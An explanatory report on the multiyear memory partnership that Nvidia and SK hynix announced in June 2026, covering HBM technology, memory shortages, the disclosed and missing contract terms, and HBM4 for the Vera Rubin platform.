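# The Nvidia–SK hynix memory partnership of June 2026

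## What memory does in an AI computer, and how it is bought

On June 7, 2026 (June 8 in Seoul), Nvidia and SK hynix announced a multiyear partnership on memory for AI computers. Nvidia, an American company, designs processors that train and run AI models. SK hynix, a South Korean company, makes memory chips and is Nvidia's largest supplier of them. The companies said they would develop new memory together, support its supply, and apply Nvidia's software to chip design and manufacturing. The announcement came during a severe memory shortage. The deal's value to each company depends on why AI computers need so much of this memory and why its makers cannot quickly produce more.

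### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

A computer keeps the data it is working on in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. Each DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores a bit of data as a small electric charge. For decades manufacturers shrank the cells and memory got steadily cheaper, but that has mostly stopped. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the increase in density over the past decade at about twofold, compared with roughly a hundredfold per decade at the industry's peak. A modern capacitor holds only tens of thousands of electrons, and if it shrinks much further, the signal gets hard to tell from noise.

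Manufacturers make DRAM on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and cut each wafer into dies, each carrying the circuits of one chip. In an ordinary server, the dies sit on modules that plug into the circuit board, some distance from the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of memory cell, but the maker stacks eight, twelve or more DRAM dies and connects them through thousands of microscopic metal-filled holes, which carry power and data up and down the stack. The base die, at the bottom, connects the memory above it to the processor.

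HBM is designed for bandwidth, the amount of data that moves each second between memory and processor. It gets this bandwidth from having many wires, each carrying signals that are not especially fast. More than a thousand wires connect the processor to a single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4 (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). A circuit board cannot hold wires packed that tightly, so the stack and the processor share an interposer, a slab with much finer wiring. The stacks also have to sit right against the processor's edge, and only two of its four edges are free, because the other two carry connections to the rest of the computer. With so little room at the edge, the only way to add capacity is to make the stacks taller.

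In HBM3E, the base die simply passes signals through. For HBM4, SK hynix and Samsung turned to foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) for a base die built like a logic chip, according to analysis by the research firm TrendForce in I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*. This allows closer integration with the processor and gives the processor's designer a reason to get involved before the memory's design is finished.

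Low-power DRAM, or LPDDR, is a different compromise. Manufacturers first made it for phones, where battery life matters more than speed, and it now goes into servers on a replaceable module called SOCAMM. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give ballpark figures for the main kinds, including DDR5, the ordinary DRAM of servers and PCs:

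| | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power | Bandwidth per watt | Capacity per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 41 GB/s | 1 GB |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 4 GB/s | 5 GB |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 17 GB/s | 5 GB |

Matching the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack would take 32 of these LPDDR5 modules. They would draw about 96 watts instead of 40, but hold 512 GB instead of 48. So HBM is better when the processor must read data constantly, and LPDDR is better when a lot of data must be kept nearby using little power.

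LPDDR is also much cheaper to make than HBM. A Korean brokerage's estimate, reported in Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix's HBM Sales Share Hits Record High Last Year*, put HBM at $1.47 per gigabit in 2025, 4.2 times the $0.349 for DRAM in general. That ratio predates the price surge of 2026 and has probably changed a good deal since. Before the surge, Ma and Patterson found, HBM's price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, an older standard DRAM, fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025. They expect the two prices to keep diverging once the shortage passes.

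### Why memory limits AI

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The processor computes them using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. It can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, and how fast it can do this usually depends on the speed of its arithmetic. But it has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and it has to read the weights from memory again for each one.

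Suppose the weights take up 100 GB, the processor must read all of them for each token, and memory delivers 20 TB (20,000 GB) a second. One pass through the weights then takes 100 / 20,000 = 0.005 seconds, so a single answer cannot come out faster than 200 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not help at all. Twice the bandwidth would double the ceiling, and so would storing the weights in half the space. (Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, in which case the 100 GB should count only the part that the processor actually reads.)

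Serving many users at once improves the picture a lot, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for every user. But each user brings a KV cache, a record of the conversation so far, and the processor must read that for each token too. If the weights take W gigabytes, each user's cache takes K, the bandwidth is B and there are N users, the total output in tokens per second is at most

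N × B / (W + N × K)

If each user's cache is 2 GB, an illustrative figure, a processor serving 50 users reads 200 GB per step, which takes 10 milliseconds. Each user gets at most 100 tokens a second, half the earlier ceiling, but the machine produces 5,000 in total. With 100 users, each gets about 67 and the total is about 6,700. Adding more users never raises the total past 10,000, because nearly all the data the processor reads is then caches, which users cannot share.

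Memory capacity can run out well before that point, because the memory has to hold everything the processor reads. Serving 100 users takes 300 GB, so a machine with 200 GB has to stop at 50. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on memory layout, makes the general point that sharing the weights raises output until capacity runs out. HBM supplies bandwidth and capacity in a roughly fixed ratio, which does not suit everyone. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a processor for fast answers to few users, argues that to get the bandwidth they want, designers have to buy capacity they do not need.

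The problem has been getting worse for years. Ma and Patterson note that one measure of arithmetic speed in Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth grew 17-fold. TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026) reports that an engineer from the memory maker Micron said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that the computing performance of AI processors roughly triples every two years, while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. Micron has an interest in saying this because it sells HBM, but Ma and Patterson work at Google, which has to buy HBM, and they describe the same gap.

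Memory also limits how many AI computers can be built. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds that limited HBM supply and limited capacity to package it beside processors have repeatedly held back production of AI chips. It adds that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, shift even more of the work toward token-by-token generation, where bandwidth is the limit.

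### Why supply responds slowly

Construction is the most obvious delay. A new memory factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*, and permits or late equipment can add to that. A factory that broke ground in mid-2026 would therefore reach meaningful output between 2029 and 2031.

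New generations of HBM take years as well. SK hynix began work on the vertical connections in 2009 and released the first HBM in December 2013. Ma and Patterson date later generations to 2016, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2026. The usual gap is three years, but HBM3E, an extension of HBM3, came one year after it.

Each generation also starts with poor yield, the share of manufactured parts that work. Tall stacks lower yield further, because one bad bond can ruin the whole stack. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, a stack with eight bonds works 0.99^8 = 92 percent of the time, and one with twelve works 0.99^12 = 89 percent of the time. Patel, Xie and Bennett point out that real stacks do worse, because small flaws that are harmless in a few layers add up in a tall stack.

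HBM also uses more silicon per bit than conventional DRAM. In May 2026 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, said that it needs more than three times as much wafer capacity, and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto (2026), in *Micron*, summarizes his remarks). Part of the reason is that the vertical connections take up room on every die. Patel, Xie and Bennett found that one of SK hynix's ordinary DRAM dies fits 85 percent more bits into each square millimeter than its HBM3 does. The rest of the difference comes from the harder manufacturing and packaging.

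A maker with no spare factory space can produce more HBM only by moving wafers over from ordinary DRAM, and it gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM for each gigabyte of HBM it gains. So a surge in demand for AI memory also creates a shortage of memory for phones, PCs and cars. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes this happening in 2026. Micron (2026) told investors in its June earnings call that supply should improve gradually in 2028, but that it could not yet see when supply would catch up with demand.

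### Three makers and one very large buyer

Only three companies make HBM in quantity for Nvidia and its competitors: South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, and the American company Micron. According to CSIS, the same three supply about 95 percent of the world's memory chips. Nvidia is the largest HBM customer, and Patel, Xie and Bennett expected it to account for most HBM demand in 2027 even as Google, Amazon and others build more of their own chips.

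Before it became Nvidia's partner, SK hynix developed the first HBM with AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, which wanted to sell more graphics cards to gamers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix* (2025) recounts this history. AMD launched the first graphics card with HBM in June 2015, but it made little impression on the market, largely because the memory cost so much. In April 2016 Nvidia launched the P100, a GPU for AI that used only Samsung's HBM2, the second generation of the memory. SK hynix was struggling to get its own HBM2 through qualification, the tests a part must pass before a customer accepts it. Employees at SK hynix began trying to avoid being assigned to the HBM team.

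SK hynix's recovery began with HBM2E, for which it changed how it bonds the stack so that heat escapes more easily. In June 2022 it began mass-producing HBM3 for Nvidia's H100, a GPU that sold in enormous numbers once the AI boom began. In 2023 it was still the only company mass-producing HBM3, as TechPowerUp's *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023* reported. It was first again with HBM3E in March 2024. That November the chairman of its parent group said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had asked SK hynix to bring HBM4 forward by six months, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Huang asked SK Hynix to bring forward supply of HBM4 chips* (2024). So Nvidia was already pushing SK hynix to develop memory faster well before the two announced a partnership.

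SK hynix came to depend heavily on Nvidia. In 2023 no single buyer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue. In 2024 Nvidia accounted for 16 percent, according to Korean press accounts cited by TrendForce. Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Earned 66 Trillion Won in U.S. Last Year* estimated Nvidia's share for 2025 at 23.9 percent, or 23.3 trillion won.

### Quarterly contracts and the memory cycle

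Companies traditionally bought memory under contracts that usually ran for one or two quarters, after which buyer and seller renegotiated price and volume, as 박 (2026) explained in *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례* for the Korean news site iNews24. Short contracts work tolerably well for a standard product such as DDR5, because one maker's memory can replace another's and a buyer can split its orders and shift them as prices change.

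HBM never fitted this pattern so well. A maker has to meet a particular customer's specifications and schedule, and may sell nothing if it misses them. Makers also commit the supply earlier. According to Otto, Micron had allocated all its HBM for 2026 by the end of 2025.

Short contracts left both sides exposed to the industry's severe cycles. Patel, Wang and Xie trace these cycles to the gap between demand, which can jump within months, and new supply, which takes years. When demand jumps, prices shoot up, and every maker responds by expanding at once. The new capacity then arrives at about the same time, often after demand has cooled. Because the makers have already paid for the factories, they do better to keep them running as long as the price covers operating costs, which pushes prices down further.

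In the boom that began in 1993, Windows raised the memory in a typical PC about fourfold, prices climbed, and makers announced roughly 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996. Prices then fell by more than 60 percent. About 20 significant DRAM makers were operating at the time, and most disappeared in later busts. Shortages around 2010 and 2017 also ended in falling prices. During the pandemic, customers worsened the shortage by ordering two or three times what they needed, so makers could not tell real demand from panic buying. In the most recent bust, Micron and SK hynix both lost money in 2023 (Fortune, July 2026).

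Sources disagree about whether the current boom will end the same way. TechInsights argues that AI has changed the market's structure, because buyers of AI servers will pay almost any price rather than go without memory. Patel, Wang and Xie expect this cycle to be larger and longer than earlier ones. SK hynix was more guarded in its filing to sell shares in the United States. According to Converge Digest's summary, the filing describes memory as highly cyclical, with shortages often followed by expansion and falling prices. The long construction times seem to fit either view, since they explain why the shortage lasts and why a lot of new capacity could arrive at once around the end of the decade.

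In 2026, Nvidia was worried about getting enough memory for the machines it had promised to customers, and SK hynix needed to know it would still have buyers when its new factories opened. A six-month contract does little to address either concern, and by June large buyers across the industry were already asking for terms of a year or more.

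## The June 2026 agreement: what was announced and what was not

Nvidia and SK hynix announced the partnership in a joint press release and at a briefing for reporters in Seoul. They did not publish the agreement. Public information about its terms comes from the release, two executives' remarks that morning, and a short passage in a securities filing that SK hynix made a month later.

### The press release

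Nvidia (2026) called the deal a "multiyear technology partnership" to advance memory for AI factories (Nvidia's name for large data centers built to train and run AI models) and to speed up the design and manufacture of chips. SK hynix (2026) published almost the same text in English. Its Korean version, *SK하이닉스, 엔비디아와 AI 팩토리용 메모리 발전을 위한 장기 기술 파트너십 발표* (2026), differs in a few important places.

The main clause concerns codevelopment, in which a supplier and a buyer engineer a part together before they settle its design. The companies said they would codevelop memory that fits Nvidia's roadmap, its schedule of future processors and systems. They named four product lines:

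- Vera Rubin, Nvidia's AI computing platform of 2026, which joins Vera processors (CPUs) with Rubin GPUs
- Vera CPUs sold on their own
- personal computers built around Nvidia's RTX Spark chip
- Jetson Thor, a computer for robots

Vera Rubin uses HBM4 and other kinds of memory, while the other three rely mainly on low-power DRAM. The term HBM does not appear in the release, although HBM is the memory SK hynix is best known for selling to Nvidia.

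Vera Rubin is a little odd as an entry on a list of things to develop. Lee (2026), in *Nvidia, SK Hynix seal multi-year pact to develop AI chips*, reported for Bloomberg that the platform was already in full production, with deliveries due in the third quarter. Nvidia had also cleared SK hynix, Samsung and Micron to supply HBM4 for it. So either the companies were counting engineering they had already done, or they meant later improvements. Any wholly new memory would more likely go into Vera Rubin's successors, which the companies did not name.

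The supply clause is vaguer. In English, the companies said the agreement "supports supply" and lets supply keep pace with Nvidia's roadmap. In Korean, SK hynix went slightly further, saying it would keep supplying memory to match that roadmap and worldwide demand for AI infrastructure. SK hynix did not promise to sell a specific amount in either language, and Nvidia did not promise to buy one. "Supports supply" could mean anything from reserving a production line to holding regular planning meetings.

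The remaining clauses cover Nvidia's software, and most of them describe work that SK hynix was already doing. The company is using CUDA-X, a set of libraries for running heavy calculations on GPUs, and PhysicsNeMo, a framework for AI models of physical processes, to speed up its simulations of how chips are made and how they behave. It is also developing digital twins, computer models of its factories on which engineers can test changes before making them.

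Much of this was already public. In October 2025, Nvidia (2025) had announced a collaboration with SK Group, SK hynix's parent conglomerate, that included HBM development, the same simulation tools and the same kind of factory model. Comparing the two releases shows how much was new in June:

| Work | Wording in June 2026 | Announced in October 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for Nvidia's AI data center systems | "will codevelop" | Yes, as HBM and other memory for GPUs |
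| Memory for Vera CPUs, PCs and robots | "codeveloping" | No |
| Supply over several years | "supports supply" | No |
| Faster chip simulation with CUDA-X and PhysicsNeMo | "is using" | Yes |
| Digital twins of factories | "is developing" | Yes |
| Joint work with makers of chip-design software | "paves the way for" | Partly: SK hynix was testing Synopsys software on Nvidia GPUs |
| Linking digital twins to older factory software and AI agents | "exploring" | No |

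The new parts of the agreement are the wider range of products, the multiyear term and the mention of supply. The software clauses mostly continue an existing project, and the summary at the top of the release makes them sound more advanced than the body does. According to the summary, SK hynix will use digital twins "to drive fully autonomous fab operations" (a fab is a chip factory). According to the body, the twins are a foundation for that goal, and the companies are still exploring how to connect them to the systems that run a factory.

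The tense of each statement doesn't reliably indicate how firm that part of the agreement is. Huang says the companies will codevelop memory, while Chey Tae-won, SK Group's chairman, says they already are. In the Korean text, the companies plan to do so. All three can be true of a long collaboration that is moving on to new products.

Nvidia also listed the codevelopment among its "forward-looking statements" and warned investors that such statements are not guarantees. American companies attach this language to almost every announcement to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits if plans change, so it doesn't indicate whether Nvidia and SK hynix have a binding contract.

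### The Seoul briefing

The executives were more specific in person. On the evening before the announcement, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had dinner with Chey and SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung. Outside the restaurant, he told reporters that the new Vera CPUs would use SK hynix's memory and that the companies were preparing for a "very, very large" second half of the year and year after (Fortune, 2026). He and Chey gave their briefing the next morning at an SK building in central Seoul.

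Huang said the deal would run for more than two years and that the companies could keep extending it, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants including SK Group* (2026). The Korean reporter 박 reported the length as "two years or more". In both accounts, Huang gave a minimum length but no start or end date. If the period began with the announcement, it could end in June 2028 at the earliest.

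Two years is short for this industry. The companies cited the "extended development cycles" of advanced memory, and a new factory needs at least three years. A two-year deal could easily end before the companies had taken a new generation of memory from planning to volume sales, and before a factory begun in June 2026 produced much. The extensions may therefore matter more than the initial term to SK hynix, which has to spend the money first. Huang described them as an opportunity, which leaves Nvidia free to decline them.

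He also said that Nvidia already bought "billions and billions of dollars" of memory from SK hynix each year and that the figure would grow substantially. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), filed for its US share sale, attributes 23.9 percent of the company's 2025 revenue to its largest customer, which it does not name. The Korean press estimated the same share for Nvidia. At that year's average exchange rate, this comes to about $16 billion, more than his description suggests.

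The same filing shows that the largest customer's share of SK hynix's revenue fell to 14.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so Nvidia's share cannot have been higher than that. Total revenue had tripled from a year earlier, so 14.8 percent still meant 7.8 trillion won, or roughly $5 billion, in three months. The likely reason for the lower share is that ordinary DRAM prices had risen sharply, which increased SK hynix's sales to other customers. Its average DRAM price rose by around 65 percent in that quarter alone. SK hynix therefore entered the June agreement less dependent on Nvidia than a year earlier, and with plenty of other buyers.

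Huang's most quoted remark was that SK hynix had been Nvidia's largest memory partner and would remain so. Read as a commitment on volume, this is weak, because Nvidia has three HBM suppliers and the largest of three can have barely more than a third of the business. Huang also did not say whether he was counting HBM alone or all the memory Nvidia buys.

Chey talked more about planning than purchases. *Chey Tae-won, Jensen Huang announce sweeping AI partnership* (Kim, Lee and Ko, 2026) reports that he described a joint research and development roadmap as a key part of the deal, intended to help Nvidia and SK adapt faster to future demand. He added that past cooperation had centered on memory but would now involve the whole SK Group. When he spoke of building AI factories together, he meant SK hynix's chip plants as well as data centers.

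Huang likewise said the companies were jointly designing a roadmap to advance both Nvidia's architecture and SK's memory (Asia Business Daily, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Nvidia to support gigawatt-scale computing infrastructure for SK, Naver* that SK Group and Nvidia would set up a working body on designing GPUs and memory to work together from the start. This was the most concrete joint engineering anyone described that day, although the newspaper presented it as part of a wider research effort on AI factories.

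Chey had another reason to speak for the whole group. On the same day, SK Telecom, a sister company of SK hynix, announced that it would build a very large AI data center on Nvidia's platform. SK Group was therefore selling memory to Nvidia and preparing to buy its processors. Kim and colleagues saw two benefits for Nvidia, a steadier supply of memory and a new outlet for its chips. The companies did not disclose the value of either deal.

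### The missing terms

A reader who wanted to know what the agreement obliges each company to do would look for at least five things, none of which the companies published:

- the price of the memory, or a formula for setting it
- the volume that SK hynix must deliver and Nvidia must take
- whether either company has promised not to work with the other's rivals
- who owns the designs that they develop together
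- what either one pays if it fails to deliver or to buy

Volume commitments and penalties matter most in a shortage or a glut. In a shortage, a memory maker is tempted to sell to whoever pays the most, and in a glut, the buyer is tempted to cut its orders. A contract that fixes the volume and makes it costly to back out protects the buyer in the first case and the memory maker in the second. Without such terms, a partnership mostly relies on each company still needing the other.

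Ownership of designs could matter for longer. Engineers from both companies might, for example, develop a better base die for an HBM stack. If Nvidia owned that design, it might be able to take it to Samsung or Micron, whereas ownership by SK hynix would make it harder for Nvidia to switch suppliers.

SK hynix's amended US filing of July 6, 2026, four weeks after the announcement, describes the partnership in three sentences, which give no price, volume, duration or penalty. The filing is an obvious place to look for these terms, because a company selling shares in the United States can face lawsuits over misleading statements or omissions. SK hynix wrote that the partnership "also includes the supply of memory semiconductors" and that the two companies "expect to collaborate" on memory for the four product lines, which is more cautious than the press release's "will codevelop". It also expected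 to integrate Nvidia's software into its design and manufacturing.

Elsewhere in the filing, SK hynix said that it and its memory customers typically agree on quantities and prices at the time of purchase. It also said that key customers may reduce, delay or cancel orders, or end the relationship, at any time. On a plain reading, this applies to Nvidia too.

But the passage does not rule out an undisclosed, binding purchase contract. "Typically" allows for exceptions, and lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to cover even unlikely problems. SK hynix attached no contract with Nvidia to the filing, but US rules generally let companies leave out supply contracts made in the ordinary course of business. Still, the filing makes it hard to treat the June announcement as evidence of a binding contract.

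The agreement does not appear to be exclusive, and this is the only term on which the public evidence is fairly clear. Nvidia had just cleared all three makers to supply HBM4, and Huang planned to meet the head of Samsung's chip business later on the day of the announcement. SK hynix wrote in the filing that it was seeking more customers among the large cloud companies, some of which design chips that compete with Nvidia's. SK hynix may still have made a narrower promise, such as reserving a jointly designed part for Nvidia, but neither company has mentioned one.

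### Supply contract or design partnership?

Journalists disagreed that day about what the companies had signed. 박 reported in iNews24 that Nvidia had signed a two-year long-term agreement (LTA), a supply contract that lasts more than a year and sets volumes and pricing rules. Lee described an agreement to design future generations of memory. Several others combined the two accounts.

Several facts support the supply reading. Nvidia was short of memory. A few days earlier, Huang had told reporters over dinner that the company needed more HBM and that the Vera CPU and RTX Spark would need large volumes of low-power DRAM. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the companies gave stable supply as a reason for the partnership. Other memory makers were also signing long contracts. 박 cites reports that Samsung had agreed many of them with large cloud companies, and Micron and the flash-memory maker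 Kioxia were moving toward such contracts too. The two-year term also fits, because it is a natural length for a purchase contract but rather short for taking new memory from first plans to volume production.

Nobody reported a volume or pricing rule that would support reading the partnership as a long-term agreement (LTA). Huang said the partnership would last at least two years but did not call it a purchase contract. 박 also wrote that the deal went beyond supply, because Nvidia was recognizing SK hynix as a company that helps design its systems.

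The design reading stays closer to what the companies published. They called the deal a technology partnership, and Nvidia's *Seoul Purpose*, a running account of Huang's trip, summed it up as an agreement to codevelop memory for four platforms. This reading also makes commercial sense. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities, told Reuters that the partnership supported the view that memory was turning from a commodity into a product made for particular customers. SK hynix argued to investors in its filing that early collaboration and deep customization make it expensive for customers to switch suppliers. If that is right, SK hynix could gain from joint design even without a guaranteed order, since Nvidia would have trouble replacing it.

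The evidence that the agreement is about design is also incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement* points out that the companies said nothing about customizing memory for Nvidia. The article predicts that they will keep developing industry-standard parts and ensure that these work with Nvidia's processors. That would be useful to both companies, but Samsung and Micron could offer standard parts too, and Nvidia could switch suppliers more easily than it could with custom memory. The article also calls demand for SK hynix's memory guaranteed, but the companies disclosed no such guarantee.

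Later events make it less likely that the June agreement fixed several years of supply. On July 24, less than seven weeks after the briefing, Nvidia and SK Group signed letters of intent for a much larger plan that included a long-term partnership to "secure and codevelop" memory (Nvidia, 2026). A letter of intent usually comes before a binding contract, and the companies would have had less reason to announce plans for long-term supply in July if the June agreement had already fixed it.

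The June agreement was most likely a commitment to plan memory together for at least two years, with purchases left to orders and contracts that the companies have not published. Calling it a "two-year supply contract" goes further than the evidence supports, though the description may prove right if a private contract with volumes was already in place.

### The share price on June 8

SK hynix's shares fell 7.68 percent on the day of the announcement and closed at 1,911,000 won, according to *Retail investors scoop up 1.8 trillion won in Samsung, SK Hynix shares* (Kim, 2026). The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell 8.29 percent that day, and Samsung, which had announced no such partnership, fell 10.18 percent. The drop in SK hynix's shares therefore does not show what investors thought of the deal.

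Strong US jobs figures had led investors to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, and technology shares fell worldwide. Business Recorder's *South Korea's KOSPI craters over 8% as Fed fears spark tech rout* (2026) reports that it was the Kospi's worst day since March 4. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix plunge more than 10% in premarket trading* (2026) reports that the index had already lost 5.54 percent the Friday before, and that both memory makers were down more than 10 percent in premarket trading by 8:24 on Monday morning. The Korean outlet Edaily published its story on the partnership twenty minutes later (Song, 2026, *SK Hynix Strengthens 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA*).

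SK hynix's share price gives no usable estimate of what the agreement was worth. The shares ended the day 2.5 percentage points better than Samsung's, and the announcement may have helped, but a one-day gap between two volatile shares is weak evidence, especially in a panic. The comparison with the Kospi is even weaker evidence, because SK hynix makes up a large part of that index. By July 3 the shares had reached 2,425,000 won, 27 percent above their June 8 close, but that was after nearly four more weeks of news about memory.

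### Huang's resignation

On November 12, 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. It gave no reason in the announcement. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and the board began looking for a permanent successor. Harvey Jones, whom the board appointed chair, said it expected "operations, customer commitments and product roadmap to continue without interruption."

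The roadmap matters most to SK hynix in that statement, because the two companies agreed to plan their memory around it. "Customer commitments" are Nvidia's promises to the buyers of its machines, so they don't cover SK hynix, which is a supplier. Any contract that Nvidia signed in June still binds it under a new chief executive. Huang's assurances at the briefing are less secure. He told reporters that SK hynix would remain the largest memory partner and that Nvidia's purchases would grow substantially, but neither assurance is in the press release.

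## HBM4 for the Vera Rubin platform

Each GPU in the Vera Rubin platform has eight stacks of HBM4 beside it, so a rack of 72 GPUs has 576 stacks containing 6,912 DRAM dies. Nvidia and SK hynix did most of the engineering on this memory before they announced the partnership, so HBM4 is the best available example of what they mean by codevelopment.

### How fast HBM4 is

The bandwidth of a stack depends on its interface width, which is the number of data connections (pins) between the stack and the processor, and on how many bits each pin carries per second. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes:

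bandwidth of one stack (GB/s) = interface width × speed per pin (Gb/s) / 8

HBM4's 2,048-bit interface is twice as wide as HBM3E's. At 10 Gb/s per pin, one stack delivers 2,048 × 10 / 8 = 2,560 GB/s, or 2.56 TB/s. Eight such stacks would give a GPU about 20.5 TB/s.

Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, lists 288 GB of HBM4 and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each Rubin GPU. The page doesn't list the number of stacks, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* puts it at eight per GPU. Each stack therefore holds 36 GB, in twelve 3 GB dies, and delivers 2.4 TB/s, or 9.375 Gb/s per pin. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives the same pin speed, relaying reporting by the hardware site ServeTheHome.

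Ma and Patterson's estimate of 1,638 GB/s for an HBM4 stack is lower than this because it assumes slower pins, at 6.4 Gb/s. Eight stacks at that speed deliver about 13 TB/s, which was Nvidia's original target for Rubin. By January 2026 Nvidia had raised the target to about 22 TB/s, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) attributes the last part of the increase to competition with AMD's MI455X. The new target required pins running at about 10.7 Gb/s, well above the maximum of 8 Gb/s provided for in the HBM4 standard, which JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published in April 2025.

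### From target to volume production

Work on a new HBM part starts with the buyer's processor. Nvidia tells the memory makers how much capacity and bandwidth it needs, how much power a stack may draw and when it wants delivery, and they reply with what they think they can build. Nvidia publishes the capacity and bandwidth in its specifications but not the power limit. At the 40 watts per stack that Ma and Patterson estimated, eight stacks would draw 320 watts, and running the same design faster would take more power. Heat from the lower dies also has to escape upward through the dies above them, so a stack can miss its target by running too hot as well as by running too slowly.

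SK hynix announced in April 2024 that it would use a logic process from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, to make the base die for HBM4. TSMC also makes Nvidia's GPUs and, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race*, assembles GPU and memory into one package. The base die has to exchange signals with Nvidia's processor at full speed, so engineers from all three companies have to agree on many details before SK hynix can settle the design. Samsung needs no outside foundry because it makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4-nanometer line. 장 (2026), in *삼성 파운드리, HBM4 확대 총력…4나노 캐파 절반이 '베이스 다이'*, reports that the dies take up more than half of that line.

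SK hynix does the stacking itself. The stacks share a package with the GPU, under one lid, which limits how tall they can be. According to 海豚研究's *从 HBM 限高到 NAND 加量，英伟达 vs 存力到底谁拿捏谁？*, an investment-research column, the limit was 720 micrometers up to HBM3E and is 775 for HBM4. If that height is divided equally among the base die and the memory layers, with the gaps included in each share, each layer of a 12-high stack has about 60 micrometers (775 / 13), compared with 46 in a 16-high stack and 86 in an 8-high stack. To fit more layers, the maker has to narrow the gaps between the dies or grind the dies thinner, which makes them more likely to warp or crack.

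SK hynix joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. It melts the solder across the whole stack in an oven, then fills the gaps with a liquid compound that hardens and helps carry heat away. Switching to this process, which the company calls MR-MUF (mass reflow molded underfill), helped it recover with HBM2E. The main alternative presses a film between the layers with heat, and 海豚研究 argues that this method works less well as the gaps shrink. Very tall stacks may eventually need hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without bumps.

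SK hynix then sends samples for qualification. Nvidia also needs to test them in the finished package, because a stack that works on its own can fail beside a GPU, where it gets hotter and must send signals across the interposer. If a stack fails, SK hynix must find out whether the fault is in the DRAM, the base die or the bonding, and then make new samples. Nvidia does not publish its tests or their results.

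SK hynix shipped its first 12-high HBM4 samples in March 2025. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年，明年资本开支将“大幅增加”* (董, 2026), an account of the company's October 28 earnings call, reports that volume production and shipments formally began in the third quarter of 2026. Moving from samples to volume production therefore took at least 15 months, compared with the two years that Huang gave as the partnership's minimum length.

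| Step | Who does the work | Joint? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting targets for speed, capacity and power | Nvidia, in talks with the memory makers | Yes |
| Designing the base die | SK hynix and TSMC, to suit Nvidia's processor | Partly |
| Making and stacking the DRAM dies | SK hynix | No |
| Testing samples and fixing faults | Nvidia tests, SK hynix fixes | Yes |
| Volume production | SK hynix | No |

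Samsung and Micron also had to meet Nvidia's targets and pass its tests, so most of the joint work on HBM4 is what any supplier must do to sell HBM to Nvidia, even without a partnership. The June agreement could make a difference by bringing SK hynix in early enough for Nvidia to change its processor to suit the memory. Neither Nvidia nor SK hynix has given an example of that happening with HBM4.

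### Nvidia's lower bandwidth figure

In its June 2026 datasheet for Vera Rubin, Nvidia still gave 22 TB/s per GPU. On October 27, 이 (2026), in *엔비디아, 베라 루빈 HBM4 대역폭 13% 하향…삼성·SK하이닉스 공급 확대 기대*, reported for the Korean newspaper ETNews that Nvidia had cut the figure on its website by 13 percent. ServerNews describes the new figures as final, and Nvidia's product page confirms those for the NVL72. The per-stack and per-pin figures here follow from the formula:

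| | June 2026 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 per Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Bandwidth per stack | 2.75 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Speed per pin | 10.7 Gb/s | 9.4 Gb/s |
| Memory bandwidth per NVL72 rack | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| HBM4 in an eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 | 2.3 TB | 2 TB |
| Memory bandwidth of an HGX Rubin NVL8 | 176 TB/s | 130 TB/s |

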